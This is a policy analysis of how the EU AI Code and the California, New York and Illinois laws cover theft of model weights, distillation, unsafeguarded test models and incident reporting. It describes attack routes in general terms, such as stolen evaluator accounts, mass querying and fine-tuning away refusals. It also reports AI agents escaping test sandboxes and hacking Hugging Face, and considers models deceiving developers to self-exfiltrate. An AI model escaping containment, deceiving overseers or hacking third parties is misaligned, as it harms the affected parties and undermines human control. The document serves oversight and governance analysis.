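Some thieves are more likely than others to share a stolen model. Criminals may sell it, and a hacktivist or an angry employee may publish it on principle. A state has good reasons to keep it secret, because publishing it would help rivals and reveal the theft. Developers therefore have a weaker case for excluding employees with access than for excluding states from the attackers they say they can withstand, although Anthropic's 2025 standard excluded both.

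The effect of a leak also depends on the kind of harm. Leaks undermine both defences most for known weapons, where the defences are otherwise strongest, because the amateurs who gain most from the model could never have stolen it themselves. For cyberattacks, a stolen model would have many ready buyers. A leak matters less for automated AI research, which needs so much computing power that few buyers could use the model, so the main danger is the state that stole it.

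A developer that excludes an attacker from its security plans must therefore give evidence that the attacker would gain little from the model and would be unlikely to pass it to someone who would gain more. Anthropic's stated reasons for the 2025 exclusions address only what the attackers themselves would gain.

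## Models and access routes the duties leave out

The duties cover only certain models and certain ways of accessing them, so a developer could plan for every plausible attacker and still have no duty to protect a particular model. Some gaps come from a single undefined word. Others arise when people outside the company hold the weights, or when an attacker can get a model's abilities without taking its weights.

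### What "unreleased" means

Three state laws require a large developer to describe how it secures "unreleased model weights": the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the act that the New York State Senate amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*. The California and New York laws define "model weight" and "deploy" but not "unreleased."

The word "released" matters most for models that a company sells through an API, an interface that lets customers' software send requests to the developer's servers. Such a model is on the market, but its weights have never left the company. If it counts as released, the company can leave it out of the cybersecurity part of its framework. A thief could then wait until launch to steal weights whose protection the company never had to describe.

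"Unreleased" can describe either the weights or the model. The rules for transparency reports suggest that it describes the model. A developer's report must give the model's "release date" even if the model is available only through an API, so "release" there means launch, and courts often presume that a word keeps one meaning throughout a statute.

There are better reasons to think "unreleased" describes the weights. SB 53 defines "model weight" as a separate term, so "unreleased" modifies that term. Its definition of catastrophic risk also covers a developer's storage of any frontier model, whether or not the model has launched. If the duty ended at launch, it would end just as the company was copying the weights onto many more servers to handle customers' requests.

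*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), a commentary on SB 1047, criticised the bill for using "deploy" and "release" without defining them. It proposed that "release" should mean providing a model's weights and code, and "deployment" should mean running a system that uses them, such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai. California's legislature later defined only "deploy."

Law firms' summaries don't settle the question. Davis Wright Tremaine omits the word and describes the Illinois duty simply as protections for model weights, while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* repeats the word without explaining it.

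The EU Code also leaves "unreleased" undefined in Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 and in the entry on background checks. The word seems to describe the weights rather than the model, so it would still apply after a model launches through an API. Commitment 6 makes security last until the weights are "publicly available for download or securely deleted," and launching an API does neither. The same commitment uses "unauthorised releases" for weights that get out. Appendix 4.3 also covers interfaces to weights "while in use," which fits a model that is serving customers. Security Management's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers*, however, takes Appendix 4.2 to be about unreleased models.

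| Situation | If "unreleased" describes the weights | If it describes the model | The Code's Commitment 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model still in training | Covered | Covered | Applies |
| Model on sale through an API | Covered | Not covered | Applies |
| Model withdrawn, copy kept on a backup server | Covered | Not covered | Applies |
| Developer publishes the weights | Not covered | Not covered | Ends |
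| Thief posts the weights online | Arguably covered, since the developer released nothing | Depends on whether the model had launched | Ends, read literally |

An API-only model therefore almost certainly counts as unreleased in the EU, and probably does in the three states. A mistake would also matter less in the EU, because a signatory that persuaded the AI Office to read the appendices narrowly would still have to meet its Security Goal. In the states, no second duty would apply if the clause were read narrowly. A developer can remove the doubt by promising in its framework to secure all weights that it hasn't published.

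### The exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. An exempt model does not need a Security Goal, encryption or a register of copies. The exemption mainly helps companies whose models are behind the frontier and leading companies that still keep older models.

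The exemption can apply soon after a model's launch. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight (downloadable) models trailed the most capable models by three months on average. By May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months. If "inferior" refers to overall ability, a model that leads the field at launch could lose the Code's protection within a year, while customers are still using it.

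The size of the gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests, but by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Companies may tune their models to public tests, which would make those results less reliable. The Code doesn't specify which tests to use, so a company that wants the exemption has a reason to choose the public ones.

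It also doesn't specify whether a model must be inferior in every field. The question arose in practice when the Chinese company Moonshot announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. If the test results were averaged, Opus 4.8 might well be exempt. But K3 did not beat it on the other five, and if any of those measured a dangerous skill, a thief could gain something from Opus 4.8 that K3 doesn't offer.

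Suppose a company trains a more specialised model on its own laboratory records. The model is worse than K3 at law, mathematics and programming, but better than any other at working out why a virus culture has failed, so a group trying to make a pathogen would want it. If only overall ability counts, the company could keep the weights on an ordinary office server without breaching Commitment 6.

The wording can support a stricter comparison, because "capabilities" is plural and might mean each relevant capability. Separate rules in the Code excuse a company from some testing when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must compare the models on each systemic risk separately and allow for uncertainty, and its model may score at most negligibly higher on any relevant benchmark. It would be odd to require more care before a company skips some tests than before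 it stops guarding a model. But the drafters could have repeated those conditions in Commitment 6 and didn't.

The better reading is to compare the models field by field, since the Code states that it should be interpreted in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risk. A company that prefers the looser reading also takes a legal risk because, as Samwald and colleagues state in the Code's objectives, following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, and the Act's own cybersecurity duty still applies.

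Even a field-by-field comparison can mislead if the company tests the wrong version of its model. The glossary calls for comparing single versions of models. A version trained to refuse biological questions will score badly on them, and may look inferior to an open model that answers. A thief could train the refusals away, so a fair comparison would measure the model's full abilities. The Code's tests for dangerous capabilities do this, but Commitment 6 doesn't require it for the comparison.

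The reply to these worries is that guarding a model has little value when anyone can download one that is better at everything dangerous. A thief gains no new ability from stealing the worse model, and the developer can spend the money on protecting its newer ones. This is right when the public model really is better at everything dangerous, and it makes the exemption sensible for most old general-purpose models.

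However, the exemption depends only on how models' capabilities compare, not on how much hardware they need. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A small group might find a slightly weaker model a tenth of that size much more useful, because the group could run it on far less hardware.

The exemption also doesn't require that the downloadable model's owner chose to publish it. If thieves post a leading company's model online, every signatory with a weaker model could claim the exemption. This follows from the same logic, but it means one company's poor security can end its competitors' duties. The state laws have no equivalent exemption, and their definition of catastrophic risk doesn't count another foundation model as a public source of dangerous information.

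### When the developer publishes the weights

Publishing a model's weights ends the duty to secure them in the EU and, on either reading of "unreleased," in the states. Researchers and businesses benefit because they can study the model and run it on their own machines. Anyone who wants to misuse the model can also run it, without the developer's filters and with unlimited time to train away its refusals.

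Measure 5.1 of the Code takes the release strategy into account, so if a developer publishes a model's weights, the safeguards must withstand fine-tuning by strangers. Few of the measure's examples suit this case. The developer can clean the training data. It can offer the model through an API first and watch how people try to misuse it before publishing the weights. It can also supply tools, such as a filter, for others to run beside the model. These tools help users such as a hospital that wants a safe chatbot, but they don't stop someone who wants a weapon, because that person won't install them.

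The decision on whether the risk is acceptable therefore matters more than any safeguard. A signatory that later finds the risk unacceptable can restrict access to a model behind an API or withdraw it, but can't withdraw copies that thousands of people have downloaded. Before it publishes the weights, it has to allow for better fine-tuning methods and tools that may appear years later. The Code suggests that developers monitor software repositories, known malware and public forums after launch. Monitoring could reveal that someone is sharing a dangerous version, but the developer still couldn't withdraw it.

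The developer of an open-weight model can't use better security to keep its assumptions about attackers consistent across security and safeguards, since everyone has the weights. It can honestly claim that its safeguards stop a class of attackers only if they would still work when those attackers hold the weights and retrain the model. Refusals that fade after a day of fine-tuning fail that test, even if they resist jailbreaks well.

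The state laws treat publishing a model as deploying it, because "deploy" includes making a model available for modification or copying. A large developer must therefore publish a transparency report and follow whatever review its framework describes. But the laws don't require the safeguards to survive retraining. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that a company can identify a substantial catastrophic risk and have no duty under SB 53 to mitigate it. Under SB 53, only a promise in the company's own framework could stop it from publishing a model with such a risk.

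The states' duties weaken further when someone other than the developer alters the model. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version," and *More on SB 53* asks whether the original developer must report changes made by a stranger. It points out that the developer may never learn of the changes and that whoever made them may be anonymous.

The law's text suggests that a model's original developer has no duty to report on a version someone else has altered, because a developer reports on what it deploys. The person who altered it probably has no duty either. A frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and someone who removes a model's refusals with 10²⁰ operations has used a millionth of that. So there may be nobody who must report on a version altered specifically to help with weapons.

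### Versions without safeguards

Developers also keep versions with few or no safeguards, often called "helpful-only" models. They need these versions for testing, because testers learn little about a model's capabilities when it refuses to answer. With some exceptions, the Code requires signatories to give their own testers and independent outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards. This requirement adds to the number of people who can use the most dangerous version.

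An attacker who steals a tester's password can gain access to a model without stealing its weights or finding a jailbreak. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists compromised credentials, accidental exposure and persistent access as dangers separate from model theft. The report, written for the British defence institute RUSI with Google's support, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send questions and read the answers. At the middle level they may also fine-tune the model, and at the highest they have the weights.

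The number of accounts and how long they stay open make a large difference. In an invented example, 200 people have access to a helpful-only model, and each account has a 0.5% chance a year of falling into an attacker's hands. If these chances are independent, the chance of losing at least one account in a year is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. If each account stays open for only one month, it falls to about 8%. The developer gets most of this improvement by closing accounts promptly, without refusing any tester.

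In the EU, a signatory must plan for this because Commitment 6 covers unauthorised access as well as theft. It must take "appropriate security measures" when it gives evaluation teams extra access, and outside evaluators must have suitable security too. But Appendix 4's detailed controls mainly concern people and software that can access the weights, so they might not cover a tester who only sends questions, even though a criminal using that tester's account could ask the model for anything. Hurel and colleagues also note that the Code calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, so two careful companies may grant very different rights.

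California and New York leave a wider gap. Their definition of "deploy" excludes giving a third party a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company that sends a helpful-only version to an outside laboratory therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report first. The cybersecurity clause also wouldn't cover an intruder who used the model through a stolen account without altering or copying its weights. The gap is smaller for use by the company's own staff, because frameworks must address catastrophic risk from internal use.

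Cutting off outside evaluators would be a poor solution. As Hurel and colleagues explain, evaluators who see only a model's answers can miss the causes of its behaviour, and deeper access allows more rigorous tests but carries more security risk. A developer could let evaluators work on its hardware and end their access when the test ends. The Code permits both measures but doesn't specifically require either. Recording what evaluators ask could also help reveal a stolen account, but under the Code a developer needs the evaluators' express permission to store or analyse their test runs.

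### Copies in other companies' data centres

Developers often run their models on cloud providers' machines. Under the Code, a signatory remains responsible for the copies on those machines. Its register must cover the weights "across all devices and locations," and it must restrict physical access to data centres, including those it does not own.

The Code also handles cloud staff better than Anthropic's 2025 policy, which led to the dispute over whether those staff were insiders. The Code's glossary defines insider threats by access to sensitive resources, whether or not the person works for the developer, so a technician who can reach the servers should count. If the developer can't check that technician's background itself, it will have to get the cloud provider to do so by contract or achieve the same objective another way.

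New York's law puts no such duty on the provider. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, companies that only host models developed by others are not frontier developers. A cloud company that also builds frontier models needs a framework only for its own models. If it carelessly lets someone copy a competitor's weights, the Attorney General can't accuse it of breaching its framework, because the framework didn't have to cover those weights.

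The developer's framework should cover copies of the weights hosted by a cloud provider, since the provider and its staff are external parties. But a developer could describe security at its own offices in detail and say only that it chooses reputable suppliers. An attacker will prefer the site that is easiest to enter, so the framework is informative only if it describes the least secure site that holds the weights.

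### Taking capabilities without the weights

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, so that the first learns to imitate the second without copying its weights. Developers do this to make cheaper versions of their own models, and outsiders can do it through an API.

New York's final law leaves out distilled models, MultiState reports. An earlier version of the bill in the State Senate counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. The version that passed in June 2025 did so only if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Like California's law, the final version defines a frontier model by the computing used to train it.

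A student model trained from scratch on another model's answers can be nearly as capable as the original but fall outside the duty. Suppose the original took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the student took 5 × 10²⁴. When a developer modifies an earlier model, the laws add the computing used to train that model to the computing used to modify it, but the student probably counts as a new model. It would then fall far below the states' threshold and also below the EU's presumption threshold, although the Commission could still designate it. The student's smaller size also makes it quicker to steal, since a file a tenth of the size takes a tenth of the time to copy.

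Neither weight security nor misuse safeguards fit well when an outsider distils a model by training an imitation on its answers. The state clause on weights doesn't apply, because nobody has modified or transferred the weights. Misuse filters are designed to catch dangerous requests, but someone building an imitation can ask millions of ordinary questions about programming or chemistry. At a hypothetical price of $20 per million words, a billion words of answers would cost $20,000. That is a fiftieth of the budget of the outside attacker in the Code, and the buyer needs no hacking skills.

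The Code might cover some of this, because it doesn't define "model theft" and the AI Office could argue that the term includes large-scale imitation. Distilling a model in breach of the terms of service may also count as unauthorised use, even when the customer's account is authorised. Limits on queries and checks for suspicious patterns would help, but a patient group can spread its queries over many accounts.

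Proposals in the U.S. Congress are more explicit. An amendment filed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) lists "systematic querying" separately from the copying of weights. H.R. 8283 also refers to the unauthorised acquisition of "model capabilities." Hurel and colleagues similarly list "capability reconstruction" separately from model theft.

Distillation is usually less useful for building a weapon than stealing weights, because the new model is trained on the original's answers. If the original refuses to explain how to enhance a pathogen, the new model won't learn that from it. Good filters therefore limit how much dangerous biological knowledge distillation can pass on. They help much less with cyberattacks, since a model that learns to find and fix software flaws also learns much of what an attacker needs.

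The imitator doesn't have to keep the original's safeguards, and may publish the student's weights. People who could neither steal the original nor afford to imitate it could then get them. If the student was good enough, it could also trigger the Code's exemption for every weaker model.

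## How thefts and safeguard failures are reported and the rules enforced

A successful attack may show that a developer planned for weaker attackers than it faced. The EU Code and the state laws all require developers to report serious incidents, but they define these incidents differently. The definitions matter most when someone has stolen the weights or beaten the safeguards but nobody is known to have been injured, because officials may still have time to prevent an injury.

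### When a thief takes the weights

Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that an outsider copied its best model's weights in February, but sees no sign that anyone has used the copy to hurt people. By that date, the developer will have reporting duties in the EU, California and New York.

Under the Code, the developer has until 6 March to tell the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. The Code sets a five-day limit for reporting "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks." This covers both a thief taking the weights and a model copying itself out. The five days run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough.

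The AI Office has the better argument that a theft of model weights can be a "serious incident" even if it has hurt nobody. The Code has separate deadlines of ten days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health or property, so its five-day rule for stolen weights would add little if one of those harms also had to occur. A developer could object that the AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as death, damage to health or serious harm to property, and that the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's. This objection could succeed in court because the Act is binding and the Code is voluntary.

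The first report covers the dates, the resulting harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. The analysis of root causes, including any failed or circumvented mitigations, can come later. The developer must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

A report doesn't have to state how strong the attacker was or whether the developer had planned for such an attacker. The AI Office can work this out by comparing the chain of events with the Security Goal. If three criminals got in within a week, the developer's measures failed against attackers it had undertaken to stop. If a foreign intelligence service spent a year on the operation, the measures may have met the Goal, but the Goal may have been too low.

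In California, unauthorised access to model weights, their modification and their exfiltration each count as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if the act "results in death or bodily injury." Lawmakers chose this condition deliberately. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they amended the bill to narrow certain categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm."

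New York's law has the same condition, which also appears in the codified text, *§ 1420. Definitions* (New York State Senate, 2026). Neither New York's 72-hour period nor California's 15-day period begins in this case.

Both states also require faster reporting in emergencies. When a critical safety incident puts people in immediate danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of finding out. Read literally, this rule doesn't cover the February theft either, because a theft isn't a critical safety incident until it has hurt someone. A developer could learn that a terrorist group has its weights and plans to use them next week, and still have no duty under these laws to tell anyone. Most companies surely would, and a court would probably look for a way to avoid this result, but it would find little support in the wording.

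Suppose criminals use the stolen model to attack a hospital, a patient dies, and the developer learns of the connection on 20 April. The developer must report this to New York's new oversight office by 23 April and to California's Office of Emergency Services by 5 May. The AI Office would have known about the theft since early March, and could have used those weeks to ask which other copies were at risk or to warn other developers about how the model was stolen.

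California officials might still hear about the February theft from an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Its whistleblower chapter defines those incidents more broadly, to include weight thefts that cause "damage to, or loss of, property." A security engineer who reasonably believes the theft has created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk can tell the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. New York's final law has no such protection, according to MultiState.

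The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered the theft. Hunton explains that it counted theft, inadvertent release or escape of model weights as a safety incident if there was "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm." The theft of a model that can help with weapons would normally meet that test. The 2026 amendment kept the 72-hour reporting deadline but required a report only after someone had been injured.

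Illinois probably has the same gap. Its act follows California's definitions closely, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes the incident definition as covering only "certain" unauthorised access to weights. Tech Jacks Solutions, describing the bill before the governor signed it, gives a reporting deadline of 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of physical harm. Reports go to both the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General.

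### When someone gets past the safeguards

In the second case, a customer finds a universal jailbreak and spends two weeks getting detailed help with a pathogen before the developer notices and closes the account. Nobody has fallen ill, and the developer doesn't know what the customer did with the answers.

The Code sets no deadline for reporting a circumvention of safeguards that has not led to a serious incident. Such a case fits better as a near miss, an event that could have become a serious incident, than as a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Office might still call it a breach, since recital 115 of the AI Act lists the circumvention of safety measures among cybersecurity dangers. But the Code's own examples of breaches are stolen weights and cyberattacks, and it deals with circumvention elsewhere.

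Near misses can reach the AI Office more slowly. If one materially undermines the developer's reasons for calling the model's risks acceptable, the developer must update its Model Report within a "reasonable" time and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. It must also reassess its overall framework if its mitigations have become materially less effective. A developer that relied on its filters to stop this kind of customer would find it hard to argue that its reasons still held. But if it fixed the flaw in a day, it might decide that they did, and the AI Office would not learn of the near miss until a later report.

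The state laws don't require a report when a customer's jailbreak causes no injury or catastrophic harm, because a jailbreak isn't unauthorised access to the weights. The 2025 version of New York's law would have treated a "critical failure" of technical controls as a safety incident if there was evidence of increased risk.

| Event | EU Code | New York, from 2027 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
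| Theft of weights, no known injury | AI Office, 5 days | No report | No report |
| Theft that results in a death | AI Office, 5 days for the theft and 10 for the death | Oversight office, 72 hours | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days |
| Safeguards bypassed, no known harm | No fixed deadline; possible Model Report update | No report | No report |
| Bypass used in a serious cyberattack, no injury | AI Office, 5 days | Only if the harm is catastrophic | Only if the harm is catastrophic |
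| Model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, showing a materially higher catastrophic risk | AI Office, 5 days if it leads to a serious breach | Oversight office, 72 hours | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days |

The last row describes the only kind of state incident that doesn't require harm. A model that tricked its developer and copied out its own weights could therefore trigger a report without causing harm, while a criminal's theft of the same file would not. The laws exclude deception that a developer deliberately provokes in a test.

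If developers had to report every bypass, the office receiving the reports would get thousands and struggle to notice the important ones. People find jailbreaks constantly, most of them are harmless, and developers pay outsiders to look for more. A rule could instead cover only bypasses that work reliably on a subject where the developer depends on its safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. Exempting weight thefts is much harder to justify, because they should be rare and cannot be undone.

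### Why SB 53 did not cover the July attack

An incident in July 2026 showed the limits of the state definition. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

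The text supports the state's position. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack fell far short of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The deception category is the closest fit, but it requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and breaking out through a software flaw isn't necessarily deception.

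Under the Code, a developer would probably have to report an attack like this within five days, because the rule covers cyberattacks that a developer's model led to. California's frontier AI law, by contrast, did not require the developer to tell anyone about this serious breach by a frontier model, even though the law was in force at the time.

OpenAI then asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. It wants developers to monitor those models for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover another attack like July's, but not a criminal who steals OpenAI's own weights or a customer who gets past its filters, so both hypothetical cases above would go unreported. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, but mainly to stop models from getting around a company's internal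 controls.

Senator Wiener drew a broader lesson. According to Pho, he said that Newsom should have gone with the original draft, SB 1047.

### Who can read the adversary assumptions

Officials need to know which attackers a developer planned for before they can compare them with the attackers who succeeded. The AI Office is best placed to know this because signatories give it their framework within five business days of confirming it, and each Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. Signatories may not redact the framework, and may redact a Model Report only where a national security law that binds them requires it. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first.

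| Reader | What the reader gets | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Full framework and Model Report, including the Security Goal | Passages that national security law protects |
| Public in the EU | Summaries, where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Anything that would weaken protections or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| California agencies | Published framework and transparency reports; confidential summaries on internal use | Redacted passages, unless an investigation obtains them |
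| New York's oversight office | Similar documents; full frameworks if it makes a rule requiring them | Redacted passages, without such a rule |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Unredacted versions and supporting material | Whatever the developer never wrote down |

In California and New York, a developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns permit, it must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) reproduces New York's clause, which is nearly identical to California's.

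The word "necessary" should make it hard for a company to redact the class of attacker it plans for. A network map or a list of unpatched flaws would plainly help a thief. Saying that security should stop criminal groups but not states reveals much less, and Anthropic has published statements like that for over a year. Secrecy is easier to justify when a company plans only for weak attackers, such as lone amateurs, because a criminal group would find that useful to know, but that is also when the public has the most reason to know.

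In practice, omission matters more than redaction. Neither law requires a framework to state what adversary the company assumes, so a cautious company can leave this out and have nothing to redact. In Europe, companies must write the Goal and submit it to the AI Office.

### The offices that receive the reports

California's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, receives incident reports from developers and the public under SB 53. It must review the developers' reports. Each large developer also sends it a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. The office may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies. From 2027 it will publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information. SB 53 gives it no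 power to inspect or fine developers.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public might never learn which company lost its weights. Confidentiality makes it easier for companies to be frank, but the affected company's customers can't take precautions if they don't know about the incident. The state office that receives the reports may accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule, if one is adopted, in place of its own.

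New York's office will be better equipped than California's because it sits in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises the cybersecurity of banks and insurers, and large developers pay for it in proportionate shares. It also has more freedom to pass reports on, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) starts the 72-hour reporting period once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't extend the deadline by delaying a formal conclusion.

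The office can also make rules, and the act gives information after a critical safety incident as an example. It could require each report to state which class of attacker succeeded and whether the developer's security and misuse safeguards were each meant to stop that class. That would link incidents to adversary assumptions, but only after someone had died or been injured. The office might also try to require separate reports of harmless thefts, but a developer would object that the legislature had just removed them from the law.

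### Outside review

Independent reviewers can see things that a regulator reading documents can't, but the rules provide for them mainly in assessing misuse. Under the Code, a company must explain in its Model Report its choice of outside evaluators for the model's tests, or justify using none. Those evaluators examine what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The company needs outside review of its weight security only if it lacks the expertise itself. The AI Office may therefore receive an independent assessment of the misuse safeguards but only the company's own assessment of its weight security.

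Of the three states, only Illinois will require independent audits. Its emergency agency and Attorney General will also receive the summary and redacted report that the developer must publish. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has raised objections about the state of the auditing field, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The objections have some merit, since few people can assess both a biological-weapons filter and a data centre.

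Testing can't settle the matter alone, because strong claims about security are extremely expensive to test. Suppose a developer says that a given class of attacker has at most a 1% chance of success per attempt. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate *p* that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Ten failed attempts leave *p* at about 26%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 failed attempts. A company could recruit 300 testers for a week to test filters meant to stop people with basic scientific training. Testing weight security against the Code's outside attacker would require 300 teams of ten professionals working for several months, at up to €1 million per team, or as much as €300 million in total.

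Regulators will therefore have to judge weight security mostly from indirect evidence, as is normal in security work. This evidence includes access logs, the register of copies, and reports of a few serious break-in attempts. When a developer claims that its weight security and its misuse safeguards both protect against the same attacker, officials will usually have much better evidence for the claim about safeguards.

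### Powers and penalties

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine providers that break the rules, withhold information or supply incorrect information.

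| | European Commission | California Attorney General | New York Attorney General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Power to restrict or recall a model | Yes | None in SB 53 | None in the RAISE Act |
| Power to evaluate a model | Yes | None in SB 53 | None in the RAISE Act |
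| Fine for not reporting an incident | Yes, for breach of the Act's duty | Large developers only | Large developers only |

The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. California's maximum for one violation would be negligible for a company of that size. A state investigation could still bring damaging publicity, and fines for several violations would add up. But state fines alone would give the company little reason to pay for stronger security or accept the embarrassment of reporting a theft.

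Every frontier developer in California and New York must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clauses apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that conceals a theft that results in death breaks the law but faces no fine under it, although the Attorney General might be able to use another statute. New York's oversight office can impose its own penalty of $1,000 a day, but only on developers that fail to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information in one.

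The Commission's power to evaluate models is better suited to checking safeguards than weight security. The Act lets it seek access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and testers need this kind of access to check a filter. The Act doesn't clearly let officials try to break into a developer's network or inspect its data centres. To check whether a developer has met a Security Goal, the Commission will rely mainly on documents and on its power to punish developers for false ones.

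### California's lawsuit and the EU's inquiries

Because SB 53 did not cover the July attack, California sued OpenAI on 16 November under older laws. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine against conduct that endangers the community. Neither claim requires a death or injury.

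According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report any of these incidents unless it injured someone or met one of the law's other narrow conditions. The law was meant to give the state evidence about AI risks, but the state had to investigate to get this number. The investigation was slow by the state's account, which alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. California would need to use the same subpoena power to read the redacted parts of a framework.

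California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, so the total will be small unless the court counts many violations. Four hundred violations would equal one maximum fine under SB 53, and a million, perhaps one for each misled customer, would total $2.5 billion. The state also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the risky practices, according to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Such an order could require particular security measures, which SB 53 can't. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

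A lawsuit is a poor substitute for a reporting rule because it comes after the event and may take years. Still, a developer can comply with SB 53 and have to defend its security in court. A company that lost its weights and told nobody could face similar claims if it had assured the public they were safe.

By October, the EU's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The exemption would be a weaker defence for any model already on sale. Relying on it is also hard to reconcile with the Code, in which both companies agreed to manage risks throughout development. But a voluntary code can't extend the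 Act, and if the exemption applies, the Commission may have no power to fine the companies.

By early December the Commission was planning formal investigations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open the investigations that month. OpenAI could also point out that the attack on Hugging Face came before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, although the underlying duties already applied.

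None of the incidents involved stolen weights, so the cases won't directly test whether a developer plans for the same attackers in its weight security as in its misuse safeguards. But the Code's security rules do cover the attacker in these cases, the model itself, because Appendix 4 calls for sandboxes to contain a model that acts as an insider. If the Commission asks what each company assumed its models could do when it built those sandboxes, it will be checking a developer's assumptions about an attacker against an actual failure for the first time.

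### Proposals for better verification

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, is the fullest study of how to carry out SB 53. It appeared on 10 November and describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the claims. Scott Singer of Carnegie was the lead writer, and Marta Ziosi was also a vice-chair of the EU Code.

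The study describes SB 53 as a critical first step. It recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem," make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It argues that early decisions, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials sort incident reports, will shape the state's approach for years.

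The two recommendations on evaluation and incidents address real weaknesses, but the description of the law is somewhat generous. SB 53 relies heavily on trusting companies, and its only checks are an office that reads what they send and an Attorney General who can sue. Better evaluators won't help much unless someone can require companies to let them in. To get more incidents reported, the legislature will probably have to remove the injury condition, at least for stolen weights.

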